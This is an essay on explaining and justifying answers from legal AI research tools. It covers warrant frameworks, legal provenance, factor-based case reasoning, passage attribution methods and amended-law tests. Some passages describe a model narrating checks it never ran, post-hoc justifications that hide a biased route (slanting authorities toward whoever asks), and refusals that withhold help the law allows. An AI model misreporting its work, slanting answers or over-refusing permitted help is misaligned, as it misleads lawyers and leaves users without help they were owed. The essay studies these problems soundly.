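A legal research product can show its steps by displaying either the model's description of what it did or entries that the software recorded as each step ran. The two look alike on the screen. If the model wrote "I checked whether later cases changed the rule," the check may never have happened, whereas a software record of the request to the citator and the reply shows that it did.

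The veteran's lawyer could compare a narrated trace with the log line by line:

| What the model writes | What a log could confirm |
|---|---|
| "I searched for exceptions to the 30-day deadline." | That the search ran, with what words, and what it returned |
| "I reviewed Rule 4(a)(1)(B)." | That paragraph (B) was in the prompt, but not that it affected the answer |
| "I confirmed that the rule is current." | That the system consulted a citator or a dated copy of the rule, and the result |
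| "I concluded that 60 days applies because the Department is a federal agency." | Only that the model wrote this sentence |

GANDR, a system from Qian and colleagues, attaches a verdict to each proposition. It records each check and its result, but the verdict is still a model's judgment.

Vendors could label which steps on the screen come from the log and which the model wrote. The lawyer could then rely on the logged steps as a record of what the system did and treat the model-written steps as suggestions about what to check.

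## The view that an explanation is a legal justification

If the government argues that the veteran appealed too late, his lawyer has to tell the court why he had 60 days. She would cite Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and point out that the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency. The court wouldn't accept even a perfect record of how a model arrived at "60 days" as a reason.

On this view, an AI tool should explain its answer the way a court explains a decision, by citing authority and giving arguments. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say in *Explaining Factor Ascription* that the explanation of a legal decision must be able to persuade the losing side and withstand an appeal. It must show why the decision applies the law properly, but it doesn't have to describe how anyone reached the decision. They mention the old joke that the law is whatever the judge had for breakfast. Even if breakfast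 might be the real cause of a ruling, the written opinion still has to justify the ruling in law.

Many legal systems require courts to give reasons for their decisions. Under Brazil's constitution, for example, a court decision is void without them (de Martim, 2026, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*).

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from justification, the argument that supports it. A chemist could get a theory from a dream and then support it with good experiments. Aufrecht (2010) argues that Hans Reichenbach originally drew the distinction between scientists' actual thinking and the "cleaned-up" arguments they present in public. A judicial opinion is a cleaned-up argument in much the same sense.

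The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom used the distinction between discovery and justification to settle a dispute about judges. Legal realists emphasized hunches and other influences on judges, while formalists emphasized reasoning from rules. Wasserstrom thought the realists were studying discovery and the formalists justification, so they weren't contradicting each other. Neil MacCormick, another legal philosopher, also concentrated on justification. According to Spaak's review of his work, MacCormick concluded that legal reasoning is ultimately about giving good justifying reasons for decisions.

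If that is right for judges, a research tool arguably should not have to meet a different standard. A model that produced "60 days" from training and then found Rule 4(a)(1)(B) did what a judge with a hunch does. The lawyer can evaluate the result the same way, by asking whether the rule gives this veteran 60 days.

### The five conditions of legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz turn this idea into a way of testing AI answers, which they call the Claim-Law Authority Warrant (CLAW) framework. Its central idea is legal warrant, a relation between three things:

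*W*(*c*, *a*, *k*)

Here *c* is a proposition, *a* is the authority offered for it (or a note that there is none), and *k* is the legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the kind of user. The proposition is warranted if the authority meets all five of these conditions:

1. It exists.
2. It supports the proposition.
3. It applies in this context.
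4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the status that the answer claims for it, such as binding law.

For example, the advice "You have 30 days to appeal" might come with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real, on topic, in force and binding, but it doesn't support the advice because it doesn't apply to the veteran's case, in which a federal agency is a party.

If the veteran had sued a private company, the same sentence with the same citation would be warranted, even though only *k* would have changed. A checker who sees only the sentence and the cited passage can't tell the two cases apart, which is the main reason to include the context in the relation.

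The framework covers only consequential propositions, meaning those that could change what the user does if they turned out to be false. For a lawyer's tool, the test is whether a proposition would need an authority in a memo or brief. "Deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually wouldn't need one, but a specific deadline would.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. The examples here are mostly variations on the veteran's question:

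| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| **Existence:** the source or quotation isn't real. | The answer cites an invented case for the 30-day deadline. |
| **Attribution:** a real source doesn't support the proposition. | The answer cites Rule 4(a)(1)(B) for "You have 30 days." |
| **Authority status:** the answer overstates a source's legal force. | It presents a dissenting opinion as binding law. |
| **Jurisdiction:** the law comes from the wrong legal system or court. | It gives a state court's appeal deadline. |
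| **Temporality:** the law is out of date or not yet in force. | It relies on *Brumfield* in a tax-summons case after the court abandoned that decision. |
| **Procedural posture:** the answer ignores the stage of the case. | It counts from the judgment while a motion for a new trial is pending. |
| **False-premise compliance:** the answer accepts a mistake in the question. | It explains why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, when she was in the majority. |
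| **Epistemic overreach:** the answer is more confident than the law or facts allow. | It names the last day to appeal without knowing when the court entered judgment. |

An answer can fail in several of these ways at once. A citator would help with outdated law, but it couldn't show that a motion for a new trial has moved the deadline.

### Choosing what to say

An answer made up only of warranted propositions can still mislead the veteran by stopping at the general rule, as can an answer with perfect citation support. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore judge the response separately, asking whether the tool should have answered, narrowed the answer, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a false premise or declined to answer. A good response often combines several of these. For the veteran, it would limit the 30-day rule to cases without a federal party, give the 60-day deadline,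 and warn that some motions change the starting date.

They also want serious mistakes to count for more. Their measure of error is

weighted error = total weight of unwarranted propositions / total weight of all propositions

Suppose a deadline has a weight of 5 and a background statement has a weight of 1. An answer with a wrong deadline and two correct background statements has a weighted error of 5/7, or 71%. An unweighted count would give 1/3, or 33%. Under the paper's proposal, the people who design each test choose the actual weights and fix them in advance.

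The result of these checks is a "warrant card" that a lawyer could read beside the answer. One for the veteran might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal context | Federal civil case, judgment entered May 1, 2026, Department of Veterans Affairs is a party |
| Proposition | The veteran has 60 days to appeal. |
| Authority | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) |
| Support | Inferential: the rule covers federal agencies, and the Department is one |
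| Status | Binding federal rule, in force on the date of the answer |
| Response | Give the 60-day deadline and warn about motions that change the starting date |
| Risk | High, because a late appeal may be lost |

"Inferential" is one of seven labels for support. The others are direct, partial, contradiction, no address (the source doesn't address the point), out of scope and unsettled. The rule never names the Department, so without the "inferential" label a strict reader might mark the citation as unsupported. The card also shows the lawyer that the answer assumes the Department is a party. If it were not, the 60-day answer would need another basis.

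### What the pilot tested

Taranukhin and Shwartz applied their labels to six questions. Two were about deadlines for appeals, one against the Department and one against a private company. The others were about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, an overruled abortion standard, a bankruptcy deadline, and a landlord in an unnamed place who won't repair the heat.

They wrote three answers to each question by hand. One stated a default rule or took the question at face value, one refused to help, and one gave only what the authorities supported. This produced 18 answers, from which they drew 42 pairs of a proposition and its authority. Counting the labels they published for each answer gives these results:

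| Kind of answer | Source is real and on topic | Warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The one default answer that passed was about the private company, where 30 days is correct. The refusals contained no unwarranted statements but left out help that the law clearly allowed.

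The pilot shows that someone can apply the labels and that the labels distinguish citing a real, relevant source from giving a warranted answer. It does not measure how often deployed tools fail, because no AI system wrote the answers. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions and gave every default answer a real source on the right topic.

The pilot is less convincing as evidence that checking warrant catches more than a careful check of citation support. According to the same labels, all five answers that failed on warrant also lacked full sentence-level support. A strict citation check would have flagged all five, though it might not have explained the problem as well.

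Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a larger test of 250 questions, with 1,500 to 3,000 pairs. They estimate it would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, plus time to prepare the sources and instructions. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely led to a different verdict than simpler measures.

### Whether the law is too contested to label

Lawyers disagree about what the law is, so two experts might label the same answer differently. If this happened often, a warrant score would depend mostly on who graded the answer.

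Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that graders should record the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. A tool should get credit for reporting that courts are divided and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law. It can still propose a change in the law, even if the argument would lose in court, as long as it states the current law accurately, marks its proposal as an argument and discloses the authorities against it.

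This works well for an open split between courts, but less well when experts disagree about whether a split exists. In the time between the two opposite rulings in *Conner*, the tax-summons case, a grader could have defended "contradiction", "unsettled" or "direct support" for the 60-day deadline.

No agreement figures exist yet for the full set of labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect graders to agree more on whether a source exists than on inferential support or the stage of a case, and want separate figures for each. Deadlines and eligibility rules seem a sensible place to start because most of them are written down.

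### Where a legal text gets its force

Even if a card is marked "in force", a lawyer may want to know what made the text law and whether anything has changed its meaning. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, calls a system causally opaque if it doesn't show the chain of official acts (such as statutes, amendments and court rulings) behind a provision or interpretation.

Here, "causal" refers to the acts that gave a text its legal force, not to whether a passage caused a model to write a sentence. De Martim argues that most explainable AI methods explain the wrong thing when the goal is legal justification. A chart of the passages that most influenced a model can't show which amendment introduced a clause.

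His main example is the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution. The text hasn't changed since 1988, but its effect on when a convicted person can go to prison has changed repeatedly:

| Year | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | HC 68.726 | Prison can begin after a conviction in the second-level court. |
| 2009 | HC 84.078 | Prison must wait for the final judgment. |
| 2016 | HC 126.292 | Prison can again begin after the second-level conviction. |
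| 2019 | ADCs 43, 44 and 54 | Prison must again wait for the final judgment. |

In 2024, the Federal Supreme Court relied on a different clause to allow immediate imprisonment after a jury verdict. A tool that returned only the constitution's text would quote it correctly, but a reader could not learn the current rule from that text.

De Martim represents this history as a chain of events and the legal states they produced:

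π(*s*ₙ) = ⟨(*e*₀, *s*₀), (*e*₁, *s*₁), …, (*e*ₙ, *s*ₙ)⟩

Event *e*₀ creates the original state *s*₀, and each later event turns the previous state into a new one. For the presumption of innocence, *e*₀ is the enactment of the constitution and the rulings are later events. To justify an answer about a date in 2017, the system would follow these events in order through the 2016 ruling.

He gives five criteria for detecting causal opacity:

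1. **Source of the current state.** The system can name the act that produced or fixed what it returned.
2. **Full history.** It can list the acts in order, from enactment to the date in question.
3. **Text and interpretation.** It shows changes in wording alongside changes made by courts or agencies.
4. **Individual propositions.** Its records are detailed enough to trace each proposition to a provision, a version, an interpretation and an official act.
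5. **A chain that others can check.** The acts and the links between them have stable identifiers, so anyone can rebuild the chain and compare it with the original sources.

*Conner* shows why a lawyer needs to see both a rule's text and how courts have interpreted it. The court didn't abandon *Brumfield* until seven years after the 2011 amendments to Rule 4. During those years, a lawyer who checked the history of the rule's wording would have seen the change, but one who searched the court's own decisions could still have arrived at the 30-day deadline.

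De Martim reports no test of any system against these criteria. He rates types of technology as weak, partial or strong, but calls the ratings a diagnostic comparison, not a measured ranking. He proposes test tasks for later work, such as reconstructing the history of a provision. His earlier paper *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) specifies an interface through which software could request these histories. He cites his earlier work as proof that such a system is possible, but says no widely documented system yet meets his requirements in full.

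Legal experts also have to build and maintain the records by entering each amendment and ruling, checking the links, and deciding what to do when a new decision seems inconsistent with an old one but doesn't mention it. De Martim wants the system to flag such cases for a person instead of guessing. He thinks this work is justified where an unnoticed error could have serious consequences, but accepts ordinary search for exploratory research.

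Even a complete history of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) wouldn't show that it is the wrong rule for the veteran. De Martim separately requires systems to return a provision's exceptions and definitions along with it, which would bring in paragraph (B) if someone had recorded the link. His framework doesn't cover applying the rule to the facts.

### Arguing from precedents with factors

Sometimes a rule is hard to apply. If the veteran missed the 60-day deadline, he could ask the district court for more time for "good cause", but Rule 4 doesn't define that term. His lawyer would have to compare his reasons with those in earlier cases.

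Researchers in AI and law have worked on this kind of argument for decades. According to *Explanation in AI and law* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, 2020), explanation has been central to AI systems for legal reasoning since the field began. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) traces the history from a language for legal rules in 1980 to systems such as HYPO, which generated arguments from precedents, and CABARET, which combined precedents with rules to handle vague terms.

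CATO, a later system built to teach students, represents each case as a set of factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favors one side. CATO has 26 factors for US trade secret disputes, 13 for each side. Its arguments have three steps: one side cites a similar precedent, the other side attacks the comparison or cites a different case, and the first side replies.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses a small example with two precedents and a new case:

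| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Took security measures; defendant used deception | Told outsiders the secret; information available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | Defendant bribed an employee | Told outsiders the secret; information available elsewhere | Defendant |
| Bribed (new) | Took security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Told outsiders the secret; product can be reverse-engineered | ? |

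The argument for the plaintiff in Bribed might go like this:

1. The plaintiff cites Deceived. In both cases the plaintiff took security measures, and it won in Deceived even though it had told outsiders the secret.
2. The defendant replies that Deceived involved deception and that nobody there could reverse-engineer the product. It also cites NoMeasures, where the defendant won despite having bribed an employee.
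3. The plaintiff answers that bribery is as improper as deception, and that being able to reverse-engineer a product is much like being able to find the information elsewhere. NoMeasures is different because the plaintiff there took no security measures.

Neither precedent strictly decides the new case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a common test, called *a fortiori* reasoning, under which a precedent controls if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. If *P* and *D* are the sets of factors for the plaintiff and defendant, a precedent that the plaintiff won controls when

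*P*(precedent) ⊆ *P*(new) and *D*(new) ⊆ *D*(precedent)

For a precedent to force a result for the plaintiff, the new case must have all the plaintiff's factors from the precedent and no extra factors for the defendant. Bribed fails this test against Deceived, because it lacks deception and adds reverse engineering. It also fails the mirror-image test for the defendant against NoMeasures, because the information isn't available elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures. The plaintiff has a good argument, but the precedents don't force the result.

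If precedents conflict, the test can force opposite results in the same new case. A lawyer would then need to know which court decided each precedent and when, and a list of factors doesn't contain that information.

### What factors explain and what they leave out

The three-step argument can produce some silly replies. The defendant's point about reverse engineering could also meet the reply that bribery cancels it out, although bribery has nothing to do with how easy it is to copy a product. Bench-Capon avoids this by grouping factors under the issues that a court has to decide:

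| Issue | Factors in Bribed | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plaintiff keep the information secret? | Security measures against disclosure to outsiders | Deceived, where security measures prevailed |
| Was the information valuable? | Security measures against reverse engineering | *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, where a drink recipe was protected although others could copy it |
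| Did the defendant use improper means? | Bribery | No factor on the other side |

This is much closer to what a lawyer would write. It omits deception because the defendant has no answer on improper means. The table also shows that the result depends on the security measures, since without them the plaintiff would have no support on secrecy or value. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) connects factor models with this kind of contrastive explanation, which shows why a case came out one way rather than another.

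But a factor model usually takes the factors as given. Mumford and colleagues illustrate the problem with *Arco v. Chemcast*, a dispute over a grommet. A model's explanation could be that Arco lost because outsiders and competitors knew the information and others could reverse-engineer the product. Arco would want to know why its patent didn't help. The court had compared the patent with Chemcast's grommet and found that a particular recess was missing, but none of the factors captures this detail.

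The veteran's question has a simple version of the same gap. "A federal agency is a party" works like a factor, and an explanation that starts from it won't help someone who doubts that his opponent counts as an agency.

Building these models by hand takes a lot of work because experts have to choose the factors and issues, decide which factors are present in each precedent, and revise the model when the law changes. With 26 factors, 100 cases would need up to 2,600 yes-or-no judgments, and the result would cover only trade secrets. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes a "significant research project" to model just Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The tool matched 97% of the actual decisions on its first pass, and the paper reports encouraging results from users. This suggests that a hand-built model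 can work very well in a narrow area, but a general research tool has to cover thousands of such areas.

Mumford and colleagues propose using a language model to identify the factors and a model built by experts to reason from them. This would save much of the reading, but an error in identifying a factor would carry through to the result even if the reasoning were sound. Their paper describes the plan but doesn't report a test.

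### When a sound justification hides a bad route

A justification can be legally sound even if the model reached the answer through bias or luck. Bench-Capon mentions a design in which a machine learning system predicts the outcome and a separate case-based system produces the explanation. The explanation could be an excellent legal argument but unrelated to why the first system made its prediction. When a factor model reaches the decision itself, the argument that justifies the decision is also a faithful explanation of it.

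Defenders of the justification view can accept this. The legal philosopher Amaya distinguishes a causal account, on which a decision is justified only if responsible reasoning produced it, from a counterfactual account, which Amaya prefers. Roughly, the counterfactual account requires only that responsible reasoning could have produced the decision. By that standard, "60 days" is justified for the veteran even if the model guessed.

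This is a good reply for a single answer with a clear rule behind it, but it is weaker where the law supports more than one answer. Suppose a tool tends to find helpful cases when a landlord asks a question and discouraging ones when a tenant asks the same question. Every case could be real, current and relevant, and every answer could have a respectable justification. The requirement to disclose contrary authority helps only if the person checking knows what the tool left out.

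Courts don't rely on written reasons alone. A judge with a financial stake in a case is supposed to step aside, however well she could justify her decision. The parties also argue against each other before a judge decides, whereas a research tool may answer one lawyer with nobody arguing the other side.

Someone without access to the model can find some of these problems by comparing answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each test question with a close variant that changes one legally important detail. If a tool gives "60 days" for both the Department and a private company, it was right about the veteran by accident. A tester could also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the user's name or whether a landlord or a tenant is asking what the law is, and check whether the authorities change.

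## Does it matter whether the model used the source it cites?

Suppose the veteran's lawyer gets the answer "60 days" with a post-rationalized citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(B). She opens the rule, finds the deadline there, and files on day 50. The appeal is on time, and it is hard to say what harm the citation did.

Someone who thinks a cited source only needs to support the answer would stop after checking that it does, but someone who thinks it matters whether the model used the source would also ask how far the lawyer should trust the tool's next answer.

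### Why support might be enough

A lawyer who reads a supporting source has checked the answer against the text that makes it right. She may also write an answer before finding a source for it, as the model does. It isn't dishonest for an experienced appellate lawyer to write from memory that parties have 60 days to appeal in a suit against the government, and then look up the paragraph to cite.

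Reading also catches an outdated memory, as long as the database is current, because the amended paragraph would contradict the answer.

A model can even answer better from memory than from the passage it receives. *Reasoning Over Recall* tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 legal cases about hearsay, trademarks and personal jurisdiction. Giving a model the statute without the court decisions that interpret it could make its answers worse than giving it nothing. Kannan, the sole author, published the paper on Zenodo, which doesn't review papers, so other researchers should repeat the test. But the result is plausible, since the models probably learned the case law in training and the bare statute may have kept them from using it.

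### Why use might matter

A model that answers from memory may rely on repealed law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. Training a model on old decisions therefore exposes it to a lot of law that no longer applies.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a possible example from India. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI correctly answered 80% to 100% of the questions on established topics in contract law. On questions about a 2018 amendment and related newer cases, they scored 70%, 60% and 50%, although there were only ten of these questions. The wrong answers tended to repeat the old law.

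Reading the cited source won't always expose this kind of error. If an amendment left paragraph (B) alone but added a new paragraph giving only 30 days in tax cases, a model working from memory would write "60 days" for a tax case and cite paragraph (B), which still contains those words. A lawyer who read only paragraph (B) would find what looks like a match. Wallat and colleagues also doubt that simple checking is enough in law, because legal documents are complex and checking them requires a nuanced understanding.

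Relying on the model's memory is a bigger problem for future answers. If a tool has been right because its model remembers well-known federal rules, its record is poor evidence that it will be right about a county ordinance or a rule that changed last month.

Strong models can now answer legal questions well from memory alone. In a test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues on 500 questions from Thai court decisions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 without sources and 7.78 when it could search the statutes. Without sources, it cited 6,157 sections that the researchers could check, and all of them existed. The decisions are public and some may have been in its training data, which could have raised the score. Still, a lawyer couldn't tell from real, relevant citations whether the model had looked anything up.

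Much of this dispute depends on how much the lawyer will read. Knowing what the model used adds little to her confidence in an answer if she reads every cited source and also looks for exceptions, but it matters a lot if she checks only a sample. The vendor needs to know either way, to tell whether updating the database will update the answers.

### Measuring a passage's influence

One way to find out whether a passage affected an answer is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of this method called C-LIME, which gives each passage an attribution score estimating how much the passage changed the model's answer.

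The method keeps the original answer fixed and measures how likely the model is to write it from different sets of passages. Language models write one token at a time and assign a probability to each. For an answer *y* with ℓ tokens and a prompt *x*, the measure is the average log-probability:

*S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

A value of 0 would mean the model was certain to write exactly this answer. More negative values mean the answer is less likely.

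C-LIME then works as follows:

1. It removes one passage or a small group of passages from the prompt and calculates *S*.
2. It repeats this with other groups, typically about ten times as often as there are passages.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts *S* from which passages were present. The weights in this linear model are the attribution scores.

For trial *i*, let *z*ᵢ be a list with a 1 for each passage that was present and a 0 for each that was missing. C-LIME chooses the weights *w* (and usually a constant *b*) that make this sum as small as possible:

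Σᵢ π(*z*ᵢ) (*b* + *w* · *z*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ)² + λ*R*(*w*)

The squared term is the linear model's error in trial *i*. The function π can make some trials count more than others, and the penalty λ*R*(*w*) discourages extreme weights.

Here is an invented example. The answer is "The veteran has 60 days", and the prompt contains paragraph (A), paragraph (B) and a decision about two companies fighting over a 30-day deadline:

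| Passages removed | *S* |
|---|---|
| None | −0.2 |
| Paragraph (A) | −0.3 |
| Paragraph (B) | −1.7 |
| Company decision | −0.2 |
| Paragraphs (A) and (B) | −1.8 |
| Paragraph (A) and company decision | −0.3 |
| Paragraph (B) and company decision | −1.7 |

If we ignore the penalty, the weights are 0.1 for paragraph (A), 1.5 for paragraph (B) and 0 for the company decision, with a constant of −1.8. These add up to −0.2, which matches the first row. Paragraph (B)'s weight of 1.5 means that removing it makes each token of the answer about 4.5 times less likely on average, since *e*^1.5 ≈ 4.5. Real figures would not fit a linear model this neatly.

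A high score is good evidence that the passage made a difference, but not that it supports the answer.

### When two passages state the same rule

Removing one passage at a time fails to show what an answer depends on when another passage supplies the same information. Suppose two retrieved cases both state the 60-day rule, and the model will write "60 days" if it has either one. Count the answer's value as 1 if the model has at least one of the cases and 0 if it has neither. Removing either case alone leaves the value at 1, so both cases score 0, although the answer depends entirely on having at least one of them.

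Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, handle this better. The method starts with no passages, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one raises the value. It then averages over every possible order:

| Order | Added by case 1 | Added by case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, then case 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2, then case 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

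The disadvantage is that an exact calculation needs a result for every combination of passages, and ten passages have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore use approximations, such as Kernel SHAP. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes Kernel SHAP as a special case of the method that C-LIME adapts, with the sampling and weights set so that the results approximate Shapley values.

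C-LIME limits how many passages it removes at once, which makes duplicates a problem again. Suppose the limit is two, and two of ten passages are duplicates. If C-LIME tried every way of removing one or two passages, weighted all the trials equally and used no penalty, each duplicate would score about 0.11 instead of 0.5, because most trials leave at least one in place. With three duplicates, all three would score 0.

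Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested L-SHAP, a form of Shapley values that takes less computation. It removes only passages that are near each other in the prompt, so it would give two duplicates a score of 0 if they were far enough apart.

Duplicates are very common in case law because courts explain their decisions by restating rules from earlier ones. A search for one statement of a rule tends to return others, often in nearly the same words, and a practice guide may repeat the rule too. An engineer who sees a row of zeros could easily conclude that the model did not use the cases.

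The model's memory can also duplicate what a passage says, and deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove that copy. If the model would have written "60 days" anyway, paragraph (B) will score close to 0 whether the model used it or ignored it. A low score therefore shows that the answer didn't need the passage, but the model may still have used it.

### Choosing passages by their influence

Attribution scores can also improve a search. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (Elganayni and Saleh, June 2026) reports an experiment on 1,116 questions about decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Each question came with a reference answer citing paragraphs that legal experts considered authoritative.

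They first had a language model answer each question from the ten passages most similar to it, and calculated C-LIME scores for those passages. Then they trained a small re-ranker to predict the scores from the question and passage alone. Finally, they retrieved 50 passages for each question, had the re-ranker choose the best ten, and gave those to the language model. They tested the re-ranker only on questions that weren't in its training data.

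Ranking by similarity put the expert-cited paragraphs at an average position of 37.4 out of 50. Random order would average 25.5, so similarity was worse than chance at sorting these 50 passages. The re-ranker moved the average to 11.1 for Mistral-7B and 12.0 for Llama-3-8B, the two language models in the test. The answers changed as follows:

| Measure | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
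|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sentences that their citations support | 74.8% | 79.8% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Match in meaning with experts' citations | 54.7% | 61.3% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Exact match with experts' paragraphs (F1) | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Reference statements that the answer covers | 13.3% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Elganayni and Saleh call the first measure "citation faithfulness", but it measures citation support. It rose by 5.0 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama. Answer correctness barely changed, and the answers still covered only about one in eight of the statements in the reference answers.

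One question was about how to decide which electronic data is relevant for disclosure in a criminal case. Similarity search returned eight passages about balancing press freedom against privacy, probably because they also discuss "criteria" and "disclosure". The model then presented rules about news reporting as rules of criminal procedure. After the re-ranker moved the right paragraph from eighth place to first, the new answer began with the correct law, but it also cited a passage about search engines that refuse to remove links, which has little to do with criminal disclosure.

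This is useful evidence that measuring influence can help a vendor find better sources. It doesn't show that the new citations were faithful, because citation support would also rise if the model wrote much the same answers from memory and had better passages to attach to them. Attribution scores for the new answers might have helped distinguish these explanations, but Elganayni and Saleh don't report them.

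Some of the improvement came simply from using a re-ranker. Without the attribution training, the same re-ranker produced a third of the gain in citation support for Mistral and 57% of the gain for Llama.

Both language models are small and old, an automatic entailment model graded the support, and no lawyers reviewed the results. Elganayni and Saleh also warn that the re-ranker could reinforce a model's biases, because it learns which passages change the answer, not which are legally right.

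The two language models often relied on different passages. Their attribution scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean they ranked the passages identically. So an attribution score describes what one model did with a passage, and a vendor that switches models can't assume the old scores still apply. The two trained re-rankers agreed much more closely, at 0.86. Elganayni and Saleh take this to mean that training removed noise and kept a shared sense of relevance. The agreement may also be partly because both re-rankers started as copies of the same model.

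### Looking inside the model

When a model's memory agrees with a passage, removing the passage can't show which of the two the model used. Researchers hope to find out by looking at activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads and writes.

Researchers can train a detector to tell whether an answer came from a supplied passage or from the model's memory. They first collect answers whose origin they know, for instance by giving the model passages that contradict its memory and noting whether each answer matches the passage or the memory. They then record the model's activations for each answer and train a simple program to distinguish the two groups. Van Dort and Heuss used another approach, activation patching, to study what leads a model to cite a source.

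A detector trained on cases where the passage and the model's memory conflict may not work when they agree, which is the case that matters most here. If both contain "60 days", researchers have no independent way to know which one the model used, so they can't easily check the detector. Wallat and colleagues similarly note the lack of known answers for testing citations.

There is little evidence on legal questions. Sadhu and colleagues looked for an early verdict in their models' activations, but they did not try to distinguish memory from retrieved text. They also found a gap between the models' ability to name the right authority and their ability to change the verdict when the authority changed. Neither larger models nor one trained for legal reasoning closed this gap.

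Even a good detector would be out of reach for most law firms:

| Method | What the tester needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or patching activations | The model's internal weights | The model's developer, or anyone using an open model |
| C-LIME with log-probabilities | Control of the prompt, and the probability of each token in a fixed answer | A vendor running its own model |
| Removing passages and comparing the new text | Control of the prompt | Any vendor |
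| Replacing a passage with amended law | Control of the prompt or the database | Any vendor |
| Asking about law that changed recently | A subscription | A law firm |

A vendor that rents its model from another company can't read the model's activations, but it can remove passages, generate a new answer each time, and measure how similar the new wording is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

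### Replacing a passage with amended law

The vendor could settle most of the practical question by changing the law in the prompt. To test the veteran's answer, it would:

1. Ask the question with the real rule and record the answer.
2. Change "60 days" to "45 days" in paragraph (B), and in every other passage that repeats the rule.
3. Ask again several times and see whether the answer becomes 45 days.
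4. As a control, reword paragraph (B) without changing the deadline and check that the answer stays the same.

If the model still writes "60 days", that doesn't prove it ignored the real paragraph the first time. But the result is bad for the lawyer either way, because the tool would also give the old deadline after a real amendment.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues have done something very close to this. They gave 13 open models the facts of 1,670 Thai cases together with the sections that the court relied on. In one version, the sections had the wording in force when the court decided the case. In the other, they had today's wording. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 against the court's decision:

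| Change since the decision | Cases | Points lost with today's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 487 | 0.01 |
| Wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Section repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The law at the time didn't include siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. The same model answered "no" with the old text and "yes" with the new one, so its answer depended on the version of the law it was given.

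The control groups make this convincing evidence that passages affect answers. It is less clear how closely the answers follow the text, since a drop of 0.45 points out of 10 is small. Across all the amended laws, the share of answers that matched the court's verdict fell only from 59.2% to 57.6% with today's text. The models may have partly ignored the new text, or many of the amendments may not have changed who should win.

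In the cases where the rule had changed, the models usually cited the right section but applied the wrong version of it. As a result, their F1 score for citing the right sections (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by only 0.04, and checking the section numbers would have missed most of the errors.

These 13 models also had little knowledge of Thai law to use instead of the supplied text. The strongest commercial models appeared only in the later tests, which didn't swap the text. A model that scores 7.40 from memory might be less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

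Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used real amendments to German law. For 115 questions, the law had changed after the models' training ended, so the models couldn't have learned the new rule. One was about whether a tenant could object to an eviction by email, which became possible in January 2025. Another 113 questions described older events, so the earlier version of the law applied. The search returned only versions that were valid on the date in question. The table shows how often the outcome was fully correct:

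| Which law applies | Model | No sources | With dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 83% |
| New law | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 83–87% |
| Old law | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 73% |
| Old law | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 79–81% |
| Old law | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 44–50% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the models used the sources. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can get some right by luck, but luck doesn't explain 83%. Neither model's legal reasoning was fully correct on any of these 115 questions without sources, but it was fully correct on about half with the statutes.

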